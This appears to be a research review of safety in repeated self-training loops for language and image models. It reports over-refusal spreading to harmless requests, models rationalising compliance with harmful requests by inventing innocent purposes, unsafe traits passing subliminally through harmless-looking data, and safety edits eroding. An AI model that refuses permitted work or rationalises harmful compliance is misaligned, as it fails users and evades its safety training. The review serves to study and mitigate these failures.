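The clearest reversal came with LoRA, after which the model produced about as many unsafe pictures as before the edit. The number of unsafe pictures rose by nine, while the built-in filter blocked only three fewer, so pictures that the filter would previously have hidden cannot explain the whole increase. The results for DoRA and full fine-tuning are harder to interpret. Unsafe pictures rose by three with DoRA and by six with full fine-tuning, but the filter blocked seven fewer pictures in each case, so the additional unsafe pictures could all be ones it would previously have hidden.

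The same test on FLUX, a newer generator, had no blocked pictures. The edit reduced the number of unsafe pictures from 11 to 3, and fine-tuning raised it to 7. This also suggests that fine-tuning partly reversed the edit, but with only 50 prompts, a difference of four could be due to chance.

He and colleagues also tracked one prompt, which asked for a man without clothes, during DoRA fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the edited model drew him clothed. By step 800 it drew him bare-chested, and the manga style had appeared at about the same time. The style did not require this change, since it can also be used to draw a clothed man.

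*SPQR* (2025) similarly found that, across several safety methods and datasets, ordinary fine-tuning could make a model more useful but less safe. A developer who tracked only picture quality would see an improvement and miss the loss of safety.

This matters for a loop because every round fine-tunes the model again. If the filter checks only beauty or prompt fidelity, a safety edit made before the first round could wear off in later rounds. He and colleagues recommend repeating such edits after fine-tuning. In a loop, that means measuring the share of unsafe images after each round and editing the model again if it has risen.

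## When does the loop make a model refuse harmless requests?

A refusal such as "I can't help with that" passes almost any safety filter because it contains nothing harmful, whatever the request was. If nothing in the loop scores usefulness, refusing is the easiest way to pass, and each round of fine-tuning makes refusals more common. An image generator can pass just as easily by producing a blank or blurred picture, or by leaving out the borderline material that filters tend to reject.

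An invented example shows how fast over-refusal can grow. Suppose a model refuses 5 per cent of harmless requests that sound dangerous, and a threshold filter keeps every refusal but wrongly rejects a fifth of the answers. If the model learns to match the filtered data exactly, each round multiplies the odds of a refusal by 1.25, and over-refusal reaches 14 per cent after five rounds and 33 per cent after ten. Relative selection is much faster if the filter scores a refusal above any answer, because best-of-4 then selects a refusal whenever at least one of the four samples is a refusal. Over-refusal rises from 5 per cent to 19 per cent after one round, 56 per cent after two and 96 per cent after three.

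### How refusals spread to harmless requests

Over-refusal can grow even if every refusal in the training set is correct. A request for help with a fake testimonial video contains the harmless phrases "can you help me" and "create a video", and the model learns to refuse requests containing those too. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, call such harmless wording a refusal trigger. They rewrote harmful training prompts to remove only the harm. For example, a prompt about stealing documents from an office filing cabinet became one about retrieving them legally. An uncensored version of Llama 3 refused 4 per cent of the rewritten prompts before safety training and all of them after training on refusals alone. After that training, it also refused 96 per cent of looser versions that dropped several of the original details.

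The wording of the refusals also matters. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, varying only the responses to the harmful requests. They tested the resulting models on XSTest, a public set of prompts that includes 250 harmless ones with alarming words, such as a question about where to shoot a good photo.

| Response to harmful requests in training | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | Harmful prompts answered, two tests |
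|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 39% | 2%, 2% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 3%, 2% |
| Reasons, then stock refusal | 60% | 2%, 4% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 2%, 6% |
| Reasons that name the requested act | 80% | 4%, 5% |

Dropping the stock sentence nearly doubled the share of harmless prompts that the model answered, but made it slightly less safe. Kim and Kim found the same trend with larger sets of safety examples.

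Stopping early may not help much, because over-refusal appears early in safety fine-tuning. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) attributes this to repeated refusal examples, whose effect carries over to similar-looking prompts.

### A model trained on its own refusals

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, used self-distillation to teach Qwen3-8B to refuse political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. They gave the model harmful political prompts with an added instruction to refuse, and a classifier kept only the responses that were refusals. The model then learned to give those refusals without the instruction. The researchers compared four ways of generating the data:

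- Single-shot makes one attempt per prompt and drops the prompt if the model doesn't refuse. This lost 19.9 per cent of the prompts.
- Graft gives each failed prompt a neutral refusal that the model wrote for another prompt.
- Escalate tries again with stronger instructions, which left only 0.2 per cent of the prompts without a refusal.
- Escalate+Graft retries first and then grafts refusals onto whatever remains.

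After four epochs (passes through the training data) with Escalate, the model refused 85 per cent of the harmful political prompts, up from 9 per cent. Its average unsafe rate on three general safety tests fell from 0.263 to 0.001, but over-refusal on XSTest rose from 0.02 to 0.74. The training prompts were all political, so much of the general safety gain probably came from the model refusing almost anything that sounded dangerous.

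Adding harmless prompts with proper answers changed the balance. The table gives results after 12 epochs, averaged over two runs for each trained model.

| Training data | Unsafe rate, general tests | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, harmless political prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.3% | 2% | not reported |
| Escalate refusals only | 0.2% | 70% | 64% |
| Single-shot refusals, plus the model's own answers to general harmless prompts | 20.6% | 3% | 31% |
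| Single-shot refusals, plus another model's answers to general harmless prompts and the model's own answers to political ones | 19.0% | 9% | 2% |

The harmless political prompts in the last row came from pairs in which one prompt asks for facts about a subject and the other for propaganda about it. In a cleaner comparison at epoch 4, adding such prompts to Single-shot refusals cut over-refusal on new harmless political prompts from 33 to 4 per cent, while refusal of the paired harmful prompts fell only from 92 to 88 per cent. Replacing another model's answers with Qwen's own also reduced over-refusal on XSTest, from 15 to 5 per cent with Single-shot and from 25 to 4 per cent with Graft.

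However, the mixtures that nearly cured over-refusal also lost most of the general safety gain. This trade-off can be avoided. López-Ávila and colleagues compare their results with *ThinkSafe*, an earlier method that trained the same model on many kinds of harmful prompts. ThinkSafe's published unsafe rates on the three tests average 5.6 per cent, with 1.2 per cent over-refusal on XSTest. The test conditions may have differed slightly, but the gap suggests that developers should train refusals on the kinds of harm they care about, rather than rely on refusals generalising from other kinds.

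This experiment trained the model for several epochs on one batch of self-generated data. The trained model never produced data for another round, so the experiment did not test a repeated loop. It does show that a single round can cause severe over-refusal. A second round with a safety-only filter would presumably make this worse, because the model would now mostly refuse harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and the filter would keep those refusals.

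### A loop that filters out both kinds of error

In *STAR-S*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a repeated loop. In each round, the model reasoned about written safety rules before answering, and a classifier discarded answers to harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones. They restarted fine-tuning from the original weights each time.

After two rounds, average over-refusal on XSTest and a similar test rose from 6.0 to 14.1 per cent for Qwen3-14B but fell from 12.9 to 11.6 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B. Filtering out needless refusals therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will make fewer of them. The filter only covers prompts in the training set, and the model may still refuse other harmless prompts.

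The increase probably came more from the rules than from repeated fine-tuning. Fine-tuning once on responses written under the same rules gave almost the same over-refusal, 14.0 and 11.6 per cent. Without the general rules, which asked for informative and helpful answers, over-refusal after two rounds was 18.7 per cent for Qwen and 15.9 per cent for DeepSeek. The researchers did not report over-refusal for each round, and they kept the number of rounds small to avoid collapse, so the experiment provides little evidence about longer loops.

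### What image generators refuse

With image generators, the refusal often comes from a separate filter that blocks the prompt or blanks out the picture. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test with 4,600 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 1,785 unsafe ones, across nine categories including privacy, copyright, violence and self-harm. One harmless prompt asks for a tutorial on using fireworks to destroy infrastructure in the video game Minecraft.

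The researchers ran up to 1,800 of the harmless prompts on systems from 2023 and 2024, which newer ones have since replaced. They counted a response to an unsafe prompt as safe if the system refused or produced a harmless picture.

| System | Harmless prompts refused | Safe responses to unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 82.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 62.2% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 57.5% |
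| DALL·E 3 through its developer interface | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 19.5% |

Safety and over-refusal rose together, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean the two rankings were identical). But the developer version of DALL·E 3 was both safer and less prone to over-refusal than FLUX or Imagen. Cheng and colleagues credit its text filter, which uses a language model to judge the prompt, so a better filter can reduce both unsafe outputs and refusals of harmless prompts. FLUX relied on checking the finished picture, and refused 87 per cent of the harmless prompts about violence but 3 per cent of those about copyright.

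In the category of illegal activities, FLUX refused 73 per cent of harmless prompts and 58 per cent of harmful ones, and the ChatGPT version of DALL·E 3 also refused harmless prompts more often. A filter with similar errors, if used in a loop, would remove more legitimate pictures than harmful ones from that category. All these rates probably overstate how often ordinary users were refused, because the researchers selected prompts that another model tended to refuse.

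Rewriting the prompts was a poor remedy. It cut Imagen's refusal rate in the illegal activities category from 48 to 2 per cent, but only 44 per cent of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning.

### Tracking both errors and adding matched prompts

Llama 3, a family of language models from Meta, went through repeated rounds of rejection sampling. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its developers tracked how often a model broke the safety policy (the violation rate) and how often it refused a harmless request (the false refusal rate) as they added harmful and borderline prompts in stages. They used a higher proportion of borderline prompts in the more difficult areas of risk. The 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter one to become comparably safe, so a mixture that suits one model may not suit another. In a loop,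 a developer could require the false refusal rate to be below a set limit before starting the next round.

Meta also tested screening English conversations with a separate classifier, Llama Guard 3. Screening only the users' prompts cut violations by 76 per cent but raised false refusals by 95 per cent. Screening only the model's answers cut violations by 75 per cent and raised false refusals by just 25 per cent. Alarming questions often have harmless answers, so screening the answers causes fewer false refusals.

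Borderline prompts work best when they closely resemble the harmful ones. Xue and colleagues paired their rewritten prompts with helpful answers to make 248 training examples, and compared these with about 22,000 general instructions. They also trained both models in the table on the same refusals.

| Llama 3, uncensored version | General questions refused | School mathematics refused | Hard over-refusal test | Harmful requests not refused |
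|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 5% | 0% | 17% | 86% |
| With 22,000 general examples | 57% | 96% | 100% | 1% |
| With 248 matched examples | 21% | 1% | 59% | 8% |

The matched examples were far more effective despite their small number, though the model still over-refused much more than before safety training. With looser rewrites, refusal of general questions rose from 21 per cent to 55–60 per cent. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which can misclassify some answers. *FalseReject* (2025) also provides training data of harmless prompts that look harmful, and reports less over-refusal after training on it. A loop that adds new harmful prompts would need matched harmless prompts in the same round, since each harmful prompt can introduce its own triggers for refusal.

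### From refusals to safe completions

Scoring usefulness and safety together removes the advantage of a bare refusal. In 2025, OpenAI adopted this approach for GPT-5, as Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. Their reinforcement-learning reward for a response is

$$r=h\cdot s,$$

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation has s = 0 and earns nothing, however helpful it is. A refusal can still earn a high reward if it explains itself and offers a useful alternative.

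Suppose a filter wrongly gives a harmless answer a safety score of s = 0.7. A bare refusal, with s = 1, would win if only safety counted. But if the answer has h = 0.9 and the refusal h = 0.1, multiplying h by s gives the answer the higher reward, 0.63 against 0.10. The same calculation could also let an answer that really is slightly unsafe beat a perfectly safe one with h = 0.5, so the safety score has to fall steeply as the possible harm grows.

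Yuan and colleagues compared this method with refusal training on otherwise identical models. Human reviewers rated 90 per cent of the new model's responses to 2,000 prompts related to illicit behaviour safe, against 87 per cent for the refusal-trained model. They found the new model's response more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 per cent. Automatic grading, however, found a small loss of safety on openly malicious requests for illicit help. The study measured helpfulness but did not directly measure over-refusal, and it used reinforcement learning rather than rounds of filtering. A filtered loop could rank its samples by the same product, but applying these results to it is an extrapolation.

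### When is some over-refusal worth accepting?

If an answer could contribute to a catastrophe, refusing many harmless requests may be worth the cost. Let p be the probability that answering a request leads to harm, H the size of that harm, and C the cost of refusing a harmless request. Refusing is better on average when

$$p>\frac{C}{C+H}.$$

If the harm is 9,999 times as bad as a needless refusal, the developer should have the model refuse whenever the risk of harm exceeds one in 10,000. Nearly everyone refused at that threshold would have had harmless intentions. For a request to write something mildly offensive, the harm is much smaller, so the same refusal rate would be hard to justify.

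The argument depends on a refusal preventing the harm. A refusal may not do so if the user can easily find the information elsewhere or get it by rewording the request. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, OpenAI's o3, a refusal-trained model, refused a question about igniting pyrotechnic material but fully answered a more neutrally worded request for the same details.

Partial answers can also make it less necessary to choose between refusing and helping. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, a model trained on safe completions was as safe as an otherwise identical model trained to refuse, and scored about half a point higher on a four-point helpfulness scale. This result weakens the case for refusing everything near a dangerous subject, but 620 prompts are too few to detect a failure that happens once in 10,000 requests.

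A developer who wants a very cautious rule can confine it to one subject more easily with a separate filter than with training. Llama Guard lets developers switch protection on or off for each category of harm. When Qwen3-8B was trained to refuse requests for political manipulation, it also refused most of the harmless prompts in XSTest.

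## Can safety decline although the training examples look harmless?

Unlike a safety filter, which keeps almost every refusal, a filter that checks only correctness discards them all because a refusal contains no right answer. Repeated fine-tuning on mathematics or programming with such a filter therefore uses only examples in which the model answered the request. Answering was the right response in each example, but training on them may also make the model more willing to answer requests that it should decline.

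### Loops that check only correctness

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested four models that had trained themselves with Absolute-Zero, a method that uses no outside training data. The model writes short programming problems and then solves them. A Python interpreter checks the solutions, and reinforcement learning rewards the model for correct solutions and for problems it can learn from.

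The researchers compared each self-trained model with its starting model, using 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, 300 from HEx-PHI, about 21,300 from SALAD-Bench and 160 requests for malicious code from RedCode-Gen. The table shows the share of safe responses (for RedCode-Gen, the share of refusals) before and after self-training.

| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
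|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B Base | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-14B Base | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-7B Coder | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B Coder | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

All 14 figures fell. A drop of 4.5 points on 400 requests could be chance, but SALAD-Bench is large enough to rule out chance, and the share of safe responses fell there by 5.7 to 9.4 points. The models almost stopped refusing requests for malicious code, which is consistent with their having just been trained to write code on request. During the same training, the 7-billion-parameter Coder model's score on 500 mathematics problems rose from 54.0 to 72.6 per cent.

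About a third of these models' responses on HarmBench were unsafe to begin with. But Shao and colleagues also found a decline in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which had already been trained as an assistant. It became less safe on 2,000 tests of agent behaviour after AgentGen trained it on planning tasks set in environments generated by a language model. SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practising on tasks of increasing difficulty, completed unsafe actions in 55.3 per cent of test tasks after self-training, up from 39.5 per cent.

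To see when safety declined, the team ran Absolute-Zero on both 7-billion-parameter models for 200 training steps and repeated the HarmBench test every ten steps. Safety trended downwards over the run instead of dropping at one point. The published curves are smoothed, so they show the trend more reliably than the size of any single change.

Shao and colleagues then looked for a cause of the decline in the problems and solutions that the 7-billion-parameter Coder model had generated. They found ordinary programming tasks and nothing explicitly harmful. They then fine-tuned the original model on all the correct solutions, which is plain fine-tuning on filtered outputs. The share of safe responses on HarmBench fell from 70.5 to 52.25 per cent, whereas reinforcement learning had lowered it only to 63.5 per cent.

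The researchers suspect that the pressure to improve at the task is a main cause. The experiment changed the training method but not the kind of data, so it doesn't isolate that pressure. It does show that fine-tuning on correct, harmless examples is enough to make a model less safe. It used one round of fine-tuning on pooled data, so it doesn't measure how much further safety would fall over many rounds.

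### A harmless cue, repeated

Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang found a much larger decline in models whose training began with their own refusals. Their paper, *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), concerns self-distillation, here with a short cue as the extra context that the model learns to do without. For a prompt x, a cue f and an answer y, training minimises

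$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\bigr),$$

where the sum runs over the words (more exactly, tokens) of the answer and y with subscript <t is the answer so far. Training changes only the second distribution and holds the first fixed as the target. After every answer, the updated model supplies both the next answer and the next target, which makes the process recursive.

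The training set was 20 harmful prompts. Before training, two open language models, Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 14B, responded to each prompt with a refusal or a safe answer. The cue was a short remark such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls". Before training, adding either remark to a prompt left the models about as safe or made them safer.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how often the trained models complied with the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, none of which was in the training set. With "Excellent" as the cue, compliance rose from 26 to 94 per cent for Phi-4 after four passes through the 20 prompts (80 small updates), and from 31 to 97 per cent for Qwen3 after six passes (120 updates). Scores for school mathematics and instruction following did not fall, so ordinary capability tests would not have detected the change.

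In those runs, the model generated its training answers with the cue present. In a milder version, the model generated the answers without the cue, so the cue affected only the target probabilities. Compliance still reached 47 to 57 per cent with "Excellent", and 73 per cent for Qwen3 with "I like Owls".

Three comparisons help to narrow down the cause:

- With the cue "Do not help with my request", compliance fell or stayed about the same. This fits the earlier experiment by López-Ávila and colleagues, in which self-distillation with an instruction to refuse made Qwen3-8B far more cautious.
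- When the researchers simply fine-tuned the models on the 20 original safe answers, compliance fell slightly.
- When they kept the original model as a fixed teacher, so that every target came from it, compliance did not rise.

The harm therefore depended on the model repeatedly becoming its own teacher. In an invented example, a model begins its answer to a harmful prompt with a compliant phrase once in 10,000 attempts, and distilling that cue doubles the odds. A fixed teacher can double them only once, but if each updated model becomes the next teacher, they double in every pass, and the probability reaches 9 per cent after ten passes and 62 per cent after fourteen. After six passes it is only 0.6 per cent, so someone who read 20 answers would have about a 12 per cent chance of seeing one that begins with the phrase.

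The measurements partly support this account. The trained models diverged further from the original with each pass, mostly in the first few words of an answer, where a refusal usually begins. But the cues did not make the original models more compliant, so the example doesn't explain why the models drifted toward compliance rather than toward more refusals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues present their account as a hypothesis and do not resolve this question.

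### How far does this result reach?

The team also tested a more realistic setup than repeating a fixed remark after every prompt. Another language model played a friendly user, either enthusiastic or practical, and was instructed to accept refusals. This simulated user praised Qwen3's answers or, in the version where feedback came first, described how it liked explanations to be written. Compliance rose from 31 per cent to as much as 55 per cent with praise and 64 per cent with stated preferences. However, the praise was unconditional, so the user also praised unsafe answers once they appeared.

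Larger models changed more. Among the Qwen3 models trained with "Excellent", compliance fell for the smallest, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and rose by 64 percentage points for the 32-billion-parameter model. It rose about as much for the 14-billion-parameter model, but both ended close to the top of the scale, which limited how much further either could rise. The researchers suggest that larger models respond more strongly to a cue, which gives self-distillation more to amplify. Smaller models also complied more often at the start, so they had less room to get worse.

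To get the headline figures of 94 and 97 per cent, the researchers saved the model in each setting after different numbers of passes, excluded versions that produced too much broken text, and reported the remaining version that scored as most harmful on a validation set. With further training, the models eventually produced nonsense. The figures therefore show how bad such a loop can get, but a developer might have stopped at a different point.

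Randomly generated harmless prompts did not produce the effect in preliminary tests, but specially selected ones raised compliance to between 53 and 83 per cent. Mixing random harmless prompts into the harmful set gave little protection. When only five of the 20 prompts were harmful, compliance still reached 72 per cent for Qwen3 and 90 per cent for Phi-4 if the model generated its answers with the cue. Without the cue during generation, Phi-4 reached 75 per cent, but Qwen3 fell to 14 per cent, below its starting point.

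No filter removed unsafe answers during these runs. A reliable filter would have passed the first answers, which were all safe, and rejected the compliant ones as they appeared. This might have stopped the decline or only delayed it, since the model's probabilities can change before its sampled answers do. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test this. Their method also trains on the probabilities of all possible next words, whereas an ordinary filtered loop trains only on the words the model chose. Their result is therefore a warning mainly about self-distillation, and only indirectly about filtered fine-tuning.

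### Traits that pass through filtered data

Filtering has another weakness if harmless-looking text can carry a harmful trait. Cloud and colleagues reported such an effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a model to love cats, then have it continue sequences of random three-digit numbers. A program discards any continuation that contains anything but numbers in the right format. The researchers then train a second copy of the model, which never receives the instruction, on the remaining continuations. This copy becomes more likely to name cats when asked for its favourite animal.

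The model that generates the data is called the teacher, and the one that learns from it is called the student. According to Xie and Hu, the effect does not appear when the two come from different base models. This suggests that the numbers reflect small differences in the teacher's weights, not a message that any reader could decode. When a student with nearly the same weights learns to imitate the numbers, its weights move in the same direction as the teacher's.

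A model that trains on its own outputs always meets this condition. Restarting from the original weights in each round still meets it, because the original and latest models share a base. If one round makes a model less safe, its solutions to math problems could pass some of that change to the next model, even if every solution is correct and contains nothing unsafe.

There is direct evidence that weakened refusals can spread through harmless training examples. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) describes weakening a teacher's tendency to refuse by altering its internal activations, then training students only on harmless data from that teacher. The students became less safe too. The transfer ratio, which compares the student's change with the teacher's, was up to 0.61 for Qwen2.5. For Llama-2 it was 0.25 to 0.32, but only once the teacher's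 refusals had weakened past a threshold. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), a student agent picked up its teacher's unsafe preference for certain actions from safe examples that had been cleaned with a keyword filter.

A misaligned teacher model can make its students misaligned without writing any of their training text. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, had student models write their own answers to harmless prompts while a misaligned teacher only scored how likely each word was. The students still became misaligned, and more strongly than when they trained on answers the teacher had written. Checking the text is therefore not enough if the scores come from an unsafe model.

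Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it was strongest when LoRA added an intermediate number of weights and disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. A student trained on data from a teacher model that favoured wolves mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers with the same system prompt as in training and 13 per cent with no system prompt, compared with 9 per cent for the original model.

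Subliminal learning is therefore an unreliable way to pass on traits, at least for favourite animals in open models. Nief and colleagues could not examine OpenAI's models, in which the original study found the effect more consistently, because the company doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Their finding also isn't a reason to dismiss progressive misalignment, since Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained all the weights.

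### Repetition alone seldom strengthens a trait

Repeated fine-tuning usually doesn't strengthen an unwanted trait with each round, even if harmless data can preserve it. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, misalignment and superstitious optimism, and then repeatedly fine-tuned the original model on answers from its latest successor. Another model scored each trait from 1 to 100.

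With enough data, a trait could persist for at least 20 rounds without growing, but with less data it often faded. When the models wrote and trained on free-form documents instead of answers, the trait grew by at least 15 points in only 12 of 270 runs. Most of the rare increases were hard to reproduce. Roe and colleagues took one run in which optimism had grown and repeated it ten times, changing only the random choices after the first model. None of the repeats showed the same rise. For sycophancy, five of ten did. Strong increases usually came with worse writing, and the most optimistic model eventually produced little except lucky emojis.

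Direct preference optimisation (DPO) was the exception. In each round, the researchers treated the latest model's answers as better than the original model's and continued training from the latest weights. Traits grew reliably, sometimes to an extreme, while the text stayed fairly coherent. This growth mostly disappeared when each round restarted from the original weights.

Continued preference training and recursive self-distillation both keep the weights from one update to the next and apply the same kind of push each time, a combination the stable loops lacked. This is a plausible reason why small changes accumulate, though no experiment has varied the two factors separately across all these methods. Restarting from the original weights is only a partial safeguard. The 52.25 per cent result on HarmBench came from fine-tuning those weights once, so there was no earlier damage for a restart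 to remove.

The experiments by Roe and colleagues were limited by small datasets, only 12 test questions per trait, and loops that did not filter for task performance. They tested whether an existing trait grows when a model is trained on its own outputs, not whether learning a new skill makes a safe model unsafe.

### Have the models forgotten what is harmful?

Researchers often describe the loss of safety as catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old abilities. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) uses this idea to explain why Llama-2 and Mistral models became easier to misuse after fine-tuning on harmless mathematics, code and film reviews. The explanation fits a loop that contains no safety examples, because nothing in it trains the model to keep refusing harmful requests.

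Models may stop refusing harmful requests even when they can still recognise them as harmful. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, tested language models trained to reason through mathematics or programming problems. Before this training, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5 per cent of the 313 requests in StrongREJECT, a safety test; afterwards, they did so for 60 to 95 per cent. Yet when asked whether the same requests were safe, the reasoning models correctly labelled 95 to 99 per cent as unsafe.

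In a substantial share of the harmful cases, the model recognised the problem in its written reasoning, then assumed an innocent purpose that the user had never mentioned, such as research or fiction. Yong and Bach also examined the internal activations of one model that had trained on only 1,000 reasoning examples. It was much more inclined to comply with harmful requests than its original version. Its internal measure of a request's harmfulness fell as it invented excuses, and artificially raising that measure made it refuse again.

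This evidence favours the explanation that models drift in a direction the filter doesn't measure. The filter rewards solving problems, and a model can easily learn a general readiness to comply at the same time. A correctness filter leaves more room for this drift than a safety filter that misses certain kinds of picture, because it doesn't check for safety at all. The evidence comes from models that weren't trained in repeated filtered loops, so applying the explanation to Absolute-Zero is an inference.

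Hidden signals explain the start of the decline less well, because subliminal learning needs a teacher that already has the trait, and the models in the self-distillation experiment initially refused every training prompt. But hidden signals could help preserve an unsafe change once it has occurred. The explanations may therefore all be partly right: training may make the model more compliant, the lack of safety examples may leave that change uncorrected, and the model's harmless-looking outputs may pass some of it on.

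### What restores safety?

If the knowledge is still there, a little safety training should restore much of the model's safety, and in some experiments it did. Yong and Bach added as few as 50 examples of reasoning about safety to a model's training data. The model then refused more than 95 per cent of harmful requests and kept its reasoning ability. Askin and colleagues took models that harmful fine-tuning had misaligned and trained them on good answers to a single type of task in a single subject, such as medical summaries. In most cases, this reduced misaligned answers to almost zero, whichever type of task had caused the misalignment.

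Repair after self-training was less successful in the misevolution study. Shao and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Base model on 1,000 pairs of safer and less safe answers. Its share of safe responses on HarmBench rose from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still short of the original 64.0. That is 13 more safe responses on 400 requests, too small a test to establish much about how complete the repair was. The repair also used outside data, which a loop designed to run on its own wouldn't have.

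Choosing safer training prompts helps only some models. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried self-distillation on the 20 harmless prompts that seemed least likely to cause misalignment. Qwen3 became slightly safer, but Phi-4's compliance rose from 26 per cent to between 47 and 55 per cent. This result is also a reason for caution about the finding that random harmless prompts are safe.

Data inspection may eventually work better if it checks how an example would change the model as well as what the text contains. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) gave teacher models a trait by adding a fixed direction to their internal activations. The weight changes that training on the teachers' data would cause were correlated with that direction, although the text showed no sign of it. They see this as a promising way to audit data, but a developer has to know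 roughly which trait to look for.

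## When should the loop be stopped?

A developer can stop the loop after a fixed number of rounds or use measurements to decide when to stop. The usual signals are a plateau in the filter's score, a win rate below 50 per cent against the previous round's model, a KL divergence above a set limit, and a falling score from an independent judge. The developer also needs to measure safety to detect a loss of it, because these signals don't.

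Stopping after a fixed number of rounds requires no measurements and limits the cost and the possible damage. But it works well only if the developer knows from similar loops how long the gains last, which varies. DreamSync stopped after three rounds, language models that judged their own mathematics stopped improving after two or three, and a small generator of handwritten digits kept improving for ten or more.

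The best number of rounds can differ between tasks even with the same method. In *Enabling Language Models to Implicitly Learn Self-Improvement*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2023) trained a model to rewrite answers and applied it five times in a row, which changes the answers but not the model's weights. For summaries, the second rewrite scored highest and the fourth lowest. For conversations, the fourth scored highest but barely beat the first, and the order could change when the researchers recalculated the scores.

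### Why the filter's score is a late signal

Suppose the filter's average score S is the true quality Q plus an error E, the amount by which the filter overrates the model's outputs. The change from one round to the next is then

$$\Delta S=\Delta Q+\Delta E.$$

When true quality peaks, ΔQ is zero. If the model is still learning to exploit the filter's mistakes, ΔE is positive, so the filter's score keeps rising until quality is falling as fast as the error is growing. In the earlier example of best-of-4 selection with a fixed reward model, true quality peaked in round four, but the filter's score was still rising in round six. If the error stays constant, as it does with an exact answer key, the score and true quality peak at the same time.

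*ReDiF* (2025) describes an image generator trained with reinforcement learning to make pictures in fewer steps. The reward kept rising, or stayed at its maximum, after the pictures had stopped visibly improving. With further training, the pictures developed artefacts that the reward didn't penalise, because the networks that calculate it don't respond to some kinds of change. The researchers call the training reward "not a valid stopping signal" and used FID on held-out data to decide how long to train.

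A plateau is more informative when the measure is hard to exploit. In *From Memorization to Creativity* (2026), a language model designed neural networks over 22 rounds, and the researchers measured each network's accuracy after one pass through its training data. They recommend stopping when, over three rounds, average accuracy has risen by less than 0.5 percentage points and the share of designs above an accuracy threshold has stayed within its confidence interval. This rule would have stopped their loop in round 18 or 19, with about 18 per cent less computation and a result within one percentage point of the final one. They wrote the rule after seeing the run, so a new loop would be a fairer test.

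The pass rate can mislead if the filter changes between rounds. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) describes a judge that trained repeatedly on its own past judgements and accepted fewer outputs each time, until it rejected nearly everything. A developer who watched only the pass rate could have blamed the model that produced the outputs for the drop.

### When the model could still improve

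A developer can also stop too early, because a flat score doesn't prove that the model has reached its limit. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) makes this argument about loops in which an AI agent examines a model's failures, creates or downloads training data to fix them, and fine-tunes the model again. It first divides each gain by the amount of added data, Δd, to get the marginal return m, and then smooths the result to give s:

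$$m_t=\frac{\text{score}_t-\text{score}_{t-1}}{\Delta d_t},\qquad s_t=s_{t-1}+\alpha\,(m_t-s_{t-1}).$$

The loop has reached a plateau when every smoothed value in the last w rounds is below a threshold ε:

$$s_i<\epsilon\quad\text{for } i=t-w+1,\dots,t.$$

The default settings of α = 0.3, w = 3 and ε = 0.1 points per 10,000 added examples make the rule slow to react. If a steady return of 2 points per 10,000 examples suddenly dropped to zero, the smoothed value would fall by 30 per cent per round, and the rule would detect a plateau only after 11 rounds without gain.

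When the score plateaus in Sage-Evolve, the agent changes how it measures performance instead of stopping. It first breaks the score down by type of failure, then adds harder test questions, and finally adds related tasks. In the breakdown for one long-document reading test, 31 per cent of answers were too long, and many of these were cut off before the end. The agent traced this to training examples that lacked written reasoning. Adding the reasoning reduced the share of overlong answers to 8 per cent and raised the score from 87.2 to 90.3.

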